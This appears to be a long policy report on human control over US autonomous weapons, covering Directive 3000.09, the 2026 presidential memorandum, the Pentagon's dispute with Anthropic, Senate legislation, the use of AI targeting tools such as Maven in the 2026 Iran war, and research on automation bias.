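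Limits set before launch work even when the person monitoring the weapon misses something. A commander might confine a drone to one valley, for thirty minutes, and to vehicles that match one model of launcher. If the limits hold, the drone can't strike a vehicle it misidentifies in the next town, however few of its decisions anyone reviews. A Department of Defense directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) finds the directive inadequate overall but welcomed the addition of geographic area and other operational limits in 2023, since the earlier edition had mentioned only time. The requirement doesn't name target type, although it could count among the other limits.

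Some defense writers would rely mainly on these prior decisions. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, wants officials to stop using terms like "human in the loop" because they imply continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This is persuasive for a missile that flies for a few seconds, because little is likely to change between launch and impact. It is less persuasive for a drone that searches for hours, since refugees may park a line of trucks in a valley that was empty when the commander approved the mission. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control include the ability to notice and react to such changes.

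Most of these conditions depend on choices that engineers make long before a battle. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. A commander who receives a drone with no abort function can't add one in the field. The commander can still shrink the search area, shorten the mission, assign more reviewers or, if the drone has a mode that waits for a human decision, insist on approving each strike.

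## Which US rules govern the move, and who is trying to change them?

Pentagon policy does not require a commander to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomous weapons, allows a weapon to fire under human monitoring, or with nobody watching, if the weapon has passed its tests and senior officials have approved it. The rules of engagement for a particular operation can be stricter.

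According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The current text dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update, and a Senate committee voted the same month to write parts of the directive into law.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve every attack, because it also applies to autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. If it did require approval of each attack, no autonomous weapon could meet it, and the directive's procedure for approving such weapons would have no purpose.

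The judgment can therefore come earlier, when an officer sets the area, target type and time limit for a drone's search. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the drone must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The officer remains responsible for the decision to send the drone.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't follow the same procedure as a staff planning next week's strikes. But without a definition, reviewers have no measurable standard to apply. The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to veto an engagement and no limit on how many engagements one operator may watch at once, so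 a weapon with a single overworked monitor doesn't clearly fail the standard.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official claims that under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That could be true if "in the loop" means only that somebody made a decision at some point. On the usual meaning, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts the official's claim.

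### Testing before and after a weapon enters service

Much of the directive is about testing. Engineers must check a weapon's hardware and software, and testers must then try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a drone recognizes launchers by their outline, testers should expect the enemy to drape canvas over real launchers and park decoys in the open. They must also look for unexpected behavior, test the weapon's defenses against hackers, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. Once the weapon is in service, the military must keep collecting data and test software changes to make sure they don't weaken critical safety features.

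The rules also require the controls to indicate clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. This matters when the default can differ from one weapon to the next, because an officer who thinks a rocket battery is waiting for an answer, when it is actually counting down to launch, would not know to veto the launch. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do.

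The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as getting the risk as low as possible by never firing.

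A congressional watchdog found that some Pentagon AI projects did not closely follow the department's guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, approval is needed again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

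At the development stage, the officials verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the fielding stage, they look for test results from realistic conditions, adequate training, a completed legal review, and a way to detect when changes on the battlefield or in the data make failure more likely.

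These officials approve a weapon for a kind of use and have no part in individual strikes. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved.

Several kinds of weapon skip this review, although they still go through testing and the ordinary procurement process.

| Weapon and use | Senior review |
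|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no mode in which it is meant to select its own targets | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised weapon that engages equipment to stop sudden or massed attacks on a base, ship, aircraft or vehicle with people in it | Exempt |
| Operator-supervised weapon that engages equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Exempt |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, perhaps a jammer | Exempt |
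| Any other autonomous weapon, including an operator-supervised one used to attack | Required twice |

The Navy's Phalanx gun is exempt from senior review when it defends a ship by shooting down missiles automatically and an operator can stop it. The exemptions for supervised defenses cover only "materiel", meaning equipment, so a gun that picked out soldiers storming a base would need senior review even with an operator ready to intervene.

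### Where an offensive weapon under monitoring falls

Suppose software selects the launcher near the bridge, and a rocket battery will fire in four minutes unless an officer objects. If the officer can stop the attack in time, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Its target is a truck in enemy territory, so the exemptions for defensive systems probably don't apply.

The exemption is for "local defense" that intercepts attacks, which describes shooting down the missile much better than destroying the truck before it fires. The directive therefore does not ban the battery, but would require both approvals or a waiver. A lawyer might argue that the exemption still applies, because the launcher threatens an air base and the exemption allows the defending weapon to be somewhere other than the base.

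This limits how easily a unit could switch from approval to monitoring. As long as an officer selects every target, the battery is semi-autonomous and exempt. A new setting that lets it choose targets and fire unless the officer objects would make it an autonomous weapon. The directive prohibits combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, from using or modifying a weapon in this way without the senior officials' approval, so a commander's standing order would not be enough to authorize the change.

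The rule depends heavily on intention, however. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected, whatever else its software could do. The military can therefore field, without senior review, a weapon that could operate alone, as long as nobody intends to use that ability. The pressure to use it would probably be greatest in a crisis, when officials have the least time for a review.

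It isn't known whether any offensive autonomous weapon has passed the review. Just Security believes the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of fully autonomous offensive weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has made no direct statement on the matter. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, so whether any are authorized depends on what a few officials have approved.

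### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last.

A waiver removes the senior review but leaves in place the human-judgment standard, the testing duties and the law of war. However, senior officials use the review to check that a program has met those duties. Without it, they would have to rely largely on assurances from the service that wants the weapon.

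A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it, explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The weapon could be in combat for weeks before the committees are told.

### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. It therefore largely leaves out decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System and the Pentagon's Agent Network. If the April 2026 targeting doctrine means only that AI will start searches, move sensors and draft strike requests, most of the change it describes needs no approval under the directive.

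The boundary would be harder to draw if a battery fired automatically on an AI agent's order. The agent and the battery together would select and engage a target, and officials would struggle to argue that the software was only giving advice. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multistep actions fit in the Pentagon's definitions.

According to NOTUS, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers in different headquarters could have shared the work of checking them. If people selected the targets, the directive did not require weapons tests or senior review for Claude, however much the officers relied on it. The law of war and the rules of engagement still applied to the strikes.

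### The president's order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires a yearly review of the directive and orders a new policy on AI use in national security systems. That policy could cover some of the software that the directive leaves out.

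Trump gave few instructions for the updated directive. The directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy favors faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. Human monitoring can meet that definition without human approval of each action. The memorandum doesn't mention the human-judgment standard. The Pentagon could therefore accept monitoring for more kinds of weapons and still comply with the president's order. It could also comply while keeping the standard as it is, because the order doesn't direct the secretary to weaken it.

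The Pentagon could also loosen its controls considerably without changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It could exempt supervised weapons that attack equipment, drop one of the two rounds of approval, or widen the meaning of "specific target group" so that a drone looking for any launcher of a certain model counted as semi-autonomous. These definitions and exemptions determine which weapons get a senior review, so they deserve at least as much attention as the general standard.

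The deadline passed on 3 September. In late September, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, indicated that the Pentagon had not released a revised directive. Searches on 4 December 2026 also found no published update, though they could have missed a notice from the preceding weeks. The Pentagon may also have finished a revision without publishing it. Any changes are therefore not public, and the 2023 text is the latest available.

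### Objections to a quick update

Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn about the risks of updating the directive quickly. He asked what would offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

Much of Senator Gallego's letter concerns dangers to the United States itself. According to his office, he asked how the update would prevent autonomous systems from killing US troops by mistake, and whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries would cause or exploit an accident to deprive the United States of its foreign bases and overflight rights. He set a deadline of 26 June and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS that month. He also told NOTUS that removing people from the decision would make it easier to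 kill and therefore easier to go to war.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, and that lawmakers must consider what adversaries are developing. That is a reason to revise the rule often, but not necessarily to weaken it.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first when it chooses weapons. The military does have an incentive to do so, but that incentive probably works best against failures that endanger US troops or waste ammunition. It is weaker when a weapon works as designed and hits a vehicle that somebody wrongly described as a launcher. Horowitz would still welcome a law from Congress that puts people at the center of decisions to use force.

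### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract can restrict the military more tightly than the military's own policy does. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" fighting force and instructed officials to put "any lawful use" terms in contracts for AI. Under those terms, a company can't forbid a military use that the law permits.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted to keep contract limits on the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The main argument about weapons from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for national defense. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should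 not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

The talks broke down in February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could also cost it business with defense contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

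The June memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but it adopts the Pentagon's position on suppliers. The White House requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

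The administration has a practical concern, because a targeting staff that relies on a company's software would struggle if the company withdrew it during a war. But contract limits are among the few restraints on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon can't waive by itself. If every contract allows any lawful use, the remaining restraints are the law and the military's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite when it likes.

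It is also unclear what a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would cover. If the phrase means only weapons that nobody can stop, the ban would not apply to a rocket battery that fires unless an officer objects.

### What the Senate committee wants

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would turn parts of Pentagon policy into law and add new duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

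| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designers must allow for "appropriate levels" | Same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Supervising and stopping a weapon | Clear procedures for turning functions off; only supervised weapons must let operators end an engagement | Supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control |
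| Records | Technology that relevant staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Monitoring after the weapon enters service | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No AI in a decision to launch or detonate one |

The draft would come close to making human monitoring a legal minimum. Covered weapons would have to allow people to supervise them and intervene, but a person would not have to approve each engagement. A battery that fires after four minutes unless an officer objects could comply. It would be harder to justify a drone that keeps choosing targets after losing contact with its operators, or the "completely autonomous systems" that US forces may need, according to the targeting doctrine.

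If the rockets hit a milk tanker, investigators could use the required records to see whether the software misread the image or the officer overlooked a warning. The repository would also cover near misses, which might reveal a recurring mistake before it killed anyone.

The bill would also cover some software that the directive omits. NOTUS reports that the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, so the phrase could be as hard to enforce in law as it is in the directive.

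Testing might be underfunded. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, as distinct from the decision to launch them.

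The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. The committee's text has no legal force unless it becomes law, and negotiators can change or remove any of these provisions when they reconcile the Senate and House versions.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

The same draft would create a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own version on 30 September. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to all the services.

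A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo in which the team's leaders plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. They aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but the leaders note that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

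The mission statement Vincent quotes is about producing large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and it doesn't mention who would decide when they fire. Creating the command would not change Directive 3000.09, so an offensive drone that selects its own targets would still need two rounds of senior approval. But if the command produces new designs quickly, the few officials who conduct those reviews could fall behind. Program managers would then have more reason to ask for waivers or to describe their drones as semi-autonomous.

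## Does the speed of combat make approval of each action unworkable?

The main military argument for giving up human approval is that people are too slow. Its proponents cite missiles that leave a crew seconds to respond, jamming that cuts the link between a weapon and its operator, more targets than a staff can examine, and enemies whose weapons may attack without human approval. Admiral Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

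These pressures require different remedies. A missile salvo can justify having people monitor the system instead of approving each action, but jamming can't, because a monitor needs the communications link as much as an approver does. A backlog of possible targets may require only better software for the people who approve strikes.

### Seconds to stop a missile

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 meters above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 meters. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometers away. (The distance in kilometers is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in meters.) If an officer needs ten seconds to confirm and approve each shot, the missile's speed determines how many shots the officer can approve before impact.

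| Incoming weapon | Speed | Time from detection to impact | Shots one officer could approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 meters a second | About 9 minutes | About 55 |
| Missile just below the speed of sound | 300 meters a second | About 90 seconds | 9 |
| Supersonic missile | 900 meters a second | About 30 seconds | 3 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the real limits are tighter because an interceptor needs time to reach its target. Still, they show that an operator may have time to approve firing at a single missile but doesn't have time to approve each shot against a dozen fast ones. Slow drones are a problem mainly when there are many of them. Cooper said Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the 2026 war, and DefenseScoop reports that a drone attack in Kuwait killed US troops.

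One approval can cover several missiles, because Directive 3000.09 lets an operator select a group of targets. An officer who sees twelve missiles could select all twelve at once, which would save most of the time that twelve separate approvals would take, but a second wave would need a second decision.

The US military accepted monitoring for this job decades ago. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in the 1980s it deployed Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air defense system, and Patriot, the Army's ground-based one, with software that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators activated it. Crews can broadly run such defenses in three ways:

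- In manual operation, people direct each step.
- In semi-automatic operation, software tracks the threats and prepares a shot, but a person must approve it.
- In automatic operation, software fires at whatever meets preset conditions, such as speed, height and direction, unless a person stops it.

The Navy's Phalanx gun has even less time, because it fires at missiles that have got past other defenses. If the gun reaches 1.5 kilometers, a missile flying just below the speed of sound is in range for five seconds before it hits. An officer could give permission to fire while the missile is 20 kilometers away, but nobody could review each burst.

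These defenses show that a military can rely on human monitoring for decades, though with accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. They are weaker evidence for letting AI start attacks routinely, because a crew turns on the automatic mode to meet a particular danger and can turn it off afterwards.

### Why the open sea is an easier case

An object that skims the waves toward a warship at nearly the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, because no civilian craft behaves that way. Nobody is aboard it, and over open water there are usually few bystanders for debris to hit. If the software mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, the ship mostly loses ammunition. Even within air defense, the case for letting software fire without human approval of each action is weaker when the object could be an aircraft with people in it, or when wreckage would fall on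 a city.

On land, a missile launcher and a milk tanker can drive along the same road at the same speed, so movement alone may not distinguish them. Whether a strike is acceptable may also depend on who is nearby, which can change within a minute. But the attacker usually has more time than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. The launcher in the earlier example stayed within reach for six minutes. If the officer can't finish checking the vehicle, the force can hold fire, whereas the crew can't delay the missile.

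Holding fire can let a target escape. Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel, recalls in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before US forces could strike. A military facing such launchers has good reason to want a faster process. But Fecteau attributes the misses of that era to manual work and too much surveillance data, and software can help with both while humans still approve each action.

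### What Maven made faster

Long before the current generation of AI, staffs had more data than they could use. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that the command left much of its information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company as saying that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

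The Maven Smart System reduces this work. Software marks possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and the system puts them on a map with data from many other sources. A user can pick a target, compare the available aircraft or batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then send the order. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

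The best-known evidence for the gain comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people in place of 2,000. Probasco (2024) based the comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on one exercise her team watched in June 2023.

The saving in labor is impressive, but the targeting cell of 2003 was working in the invasion of Iraq, while the corps was training with simulations and live fire at practice targets. The comparison also concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show whether 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000.

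The corps achieved this while keeping approval in place. In the version of Maven that Probasco describes, a strike request still goes up the chain of command, but the software makes it faster to prepare and pass along.

Approval may have been a small part of the delay in the first place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such technology his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. These figures are his recollection, not a measurement.

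Suppose preparing a strike takes 97 minutes to gather data, 3 minutes to analyze it, and 5 minutes for a commander to approve the strike. Abolishing approval would shorten the 105-minute total by less than 5%. If software makes the gathering ten times faster, the total falls to 17.7 minutes with approval still in place.

Faster target production also makes approval a larger share of the total time, now 28%. CSIS reports an anonymous official's claim that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognizes objects in images. The public can't check those figures, but if data gathering became 50 times faster, approval would take up half of the remaining ten minutes. Faster target production therefore weakens the claim that approval is what slows strikes today, but it will make removing approval more tempting in the future.

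Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Twenty people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each. If each decision took a three-minute check, the Army would need 50 people on the task at all times. It could assign them and still use far fewer than 2,000 people, but it would lose some of the staff savings that made the system attractive.

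How the military measures success will influence that choice. In his Modern War Institute article, Crifasi calls time the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting, though he also wants doctrine to require human intervention at set points. A unit that measured only time would record a skipped check as an improvement. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine, militaries may give up human consideration to gain speed.

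The time saved could instead go into better checks. Some targeting experts quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* suggest that software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was the Pentagon's largest test of these tools. Stanley said the military had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense, 2026). Cooper said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, while people still decided whether to fire.

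The pace doesn't show that human approval had become impossible. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but averaged roughly 340 a day over the whole period. The early peak most likely occurred because planners had prepared many of those strikes before the war started. Some targets also couldn't move. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000, and a commander can usually take another hour to decide whether to strike a factory without losing the target.

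Many air strikes take days to arrange. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an air tasking cycle that needs 72 hours of lead time to coordinate aircraft and crews. A commander could deliberate for half an hour and use less than 1% of that time. They think AI could shorten the cycle greatly, mainly by retrieving data that individual units keep in spreadsheets and slides. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) adds that the Iran war exposed a need for better planning over an even longer period, 90 days.

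AI also helped with tasks other than choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds so that they could share it with drone operators, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Removing this delay gives operators better information without taking any decision away from them.

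The official claims about AI's effect on the war are hard to test. Common Dreams reported that Stanley said in a sworn court statement that a version of Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Yet CSIS says Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language features until then. Both companies' models may have played a part, but neither account shows what would have happened without them.

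The comparisons with earlier wars don't match well either. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper describing the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If the military managed about half that scale in 2003 without Maven, the tenfold figure must measure something narrower than the number of strikes, perhaps output per staff member. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that Congress and the public often lack even basic information on how well military AI works.

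Human involvement did not prevent a US missile from hitting the school in Minab on the first day of the war. Fecteau says people had validated the target and thinks outdated intelligence was the likely cause. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a congressional hearing where witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI. This is an objection to rushed approval, but it does not support monitoring, because the same person would be just as rushed.

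### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming blocks vetoes as well as approvals, so it is a reason to make the decision before the link fails, or to send weapons that nobody can supervise.

Weapons that need no communications link after launch have long existed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that early Tomahawk missiles navigated by comparing the ground below with stored terrain maps. A person had chosen the target, so the attack still had human approval even though the missile guided itself in flight.

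Drone makers in Ukraine have applied a similar idea to much smaller weapons. With terminal guidance, a pilot sees a vehicle through the drone's camera and locks on to it. If jamming breaks the link near the end of the flight, software keeps the drone on course for that vehicle. A US weapon that worked this way would normally count as semi-autonomous, though the pilot could not call off the attack in the few seconds after the link broke.

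The arrangement becomes riskier as the time between choosing the target and hitting it grows. Smoke or a bus may hide the vehicle, and if the software then picks whatever looks most similar, it has in effect selected a new target. Designers can make the drone abort instead, though more drones will then miss. Public evidence that drones in Ukraine routinely choose their own targets is much harder to verify than evidence of terminal guidance. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the Minab strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

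Terminal guidance doesn't help if nobody has found the target yet. When a drone must search a jammed valley for a hidden launcher, an operator can't approve the strike once the drone finds one, so jamming does make approval of each strike unworkable in this case. A commander can still set limits before launch, or send a drone that only takes pictures and returns.

### Enemies who may not wait

Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of the Army's modernization command, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. He did not name a weapon or give public evidence, so the statement is best treated as a former official's assessment.

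Even if Coffman is right, his example shows little about who would win. A gun that fires at anything that moves may be quick, but it will also fire at farmers and its owner's troops. Another retired officer in the same article, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, compared autonomous weapons with land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe.

Public evidence is firmer on Chinese software that helps people make decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list China's experiments with decision-support systems alongside Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. Those experiments are a reason for the United States to speed up its own analysis, but they don't establish that China lets weapons attack without approval.

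An enemy's choice to skip approval would matter most when both sides are hunting each other. If two rocket batteries detect each other at the same moment, and one fires immediately while the other waits three minutes for an officer's approval, the second may not survive to fire. Letting the battery's own commander approve the strike would shorten the delay but might not eliminate it. Most other targets involve a less direct contest. For example, if China automated its strikes on bridges, that would give the United States no reason to stop reviewing its own strikes on bridges.

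In November 2023, Bajak reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that few experts or officials disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Experts expected fast data processing and drone swarms to push people into supervisory roles. Three years later, there is still no public sign of a fully autonomous offensive weapon in US service. The experts may have been wrong only about the date, since large numbers of cheap drones make it harder for people to approve each action.

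Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, also doubts that the change has come very far. At a conference in May 2026, he said very few weapons on the battlefield, if any, use "true AI at the edge", meaning AI that runs on the weapon itself. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) quotes him as saying there will "always be a human in the loop" when his forces use violence.

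Bradley told the same audience that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people are confident it will strike only where they intend, according to the Associated Press. He wants the military to keep its existing trials and standards for new technology. Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown research center where Probasco works, told the AP that the public underestimates commanders' caution. She said commanders want to strike on a large scale but also to avoid killing civilians or their own side. Their caution is some protection against a rush to automate, though it may weaken when they think they are losing.

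### When both sides' machines respond

Speed can also endanger the side that has it. Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same stretch of sea, and each country has programmed its drones to fire back if attacked. A software error causes one drone to mistake a radar signal for the start of an attack, so it fires as programmed. The other side's drones follow their own instructions and return fire, more drones join in, and both countries lose aircraft before either president knows that anything has happened.

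If human approval had been required, the second side's drones would have waited for an officer, who might have noticed that the first shot made no sense. Monitoring would help only if the veto window were long enough for someone to learn what had happened on the other side, and a fast exchange doesn't allow that much time.

This argument rests mostly on reasoning about how such systems would interact, so it gives no reliable estimate of the risk. Fast defenses may also prevent escalation, because a president faces less pressure to retaliate when a warship has shot down incoming missiles than when it has been sunk.

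But intercepting a missile is different from attacking whoever launched it. Automatic interception ends when the missiles stop coming, while an automatic strike on a launcher in enemy territory gives the enemy a new reason to fire. A military could therefore let Aegis shoot down missiles while a person monitors it, and still require a person to approve the counterattack. The delay might let the launcher escape, but it would give leaders time to find out whether the attack was deliberate.

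They may find that hard to establish. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports a special operations leader's warning that AI-enabled deception makes a large war more likely. A forged message or a false radar track could mislead people as well as software, but people can at least telephone the other side before they respond. Bradley said in May that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare event that nobody foresaw. The opening minutes of a war between major powers could well be such an event.

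## How well do people catch a machine's errors when they monitor or approve?

To hold a strike because something looks odd, an officer must first suspect that the machine is wrong, and automation bias makes that suspicion less likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes this bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it.

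Approvers and monitors can both make errors of commission and omission. An approver who accepts a milk tanker as a missile launcher makes an error of commission, as does a monitor who sees the tanker on the screen and lets the countdown run. An officer in either role who assumes that the software would have flagged a school makes an error of omission if the software failed to flag it.

### Students with gauges and an aid

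Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included steering and watching gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them the aid could fail but the gauges were reliable.

When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

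These students weren't pilots and no lives were at stake, so we can't infer much from the percentages about how often a targeting staff would err. But the comparison between the groups is troubling because students with the aid could read the same gauges as those without it, and many evidently stopped checking them.

### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested people on a task closer to a military decision: identifying whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

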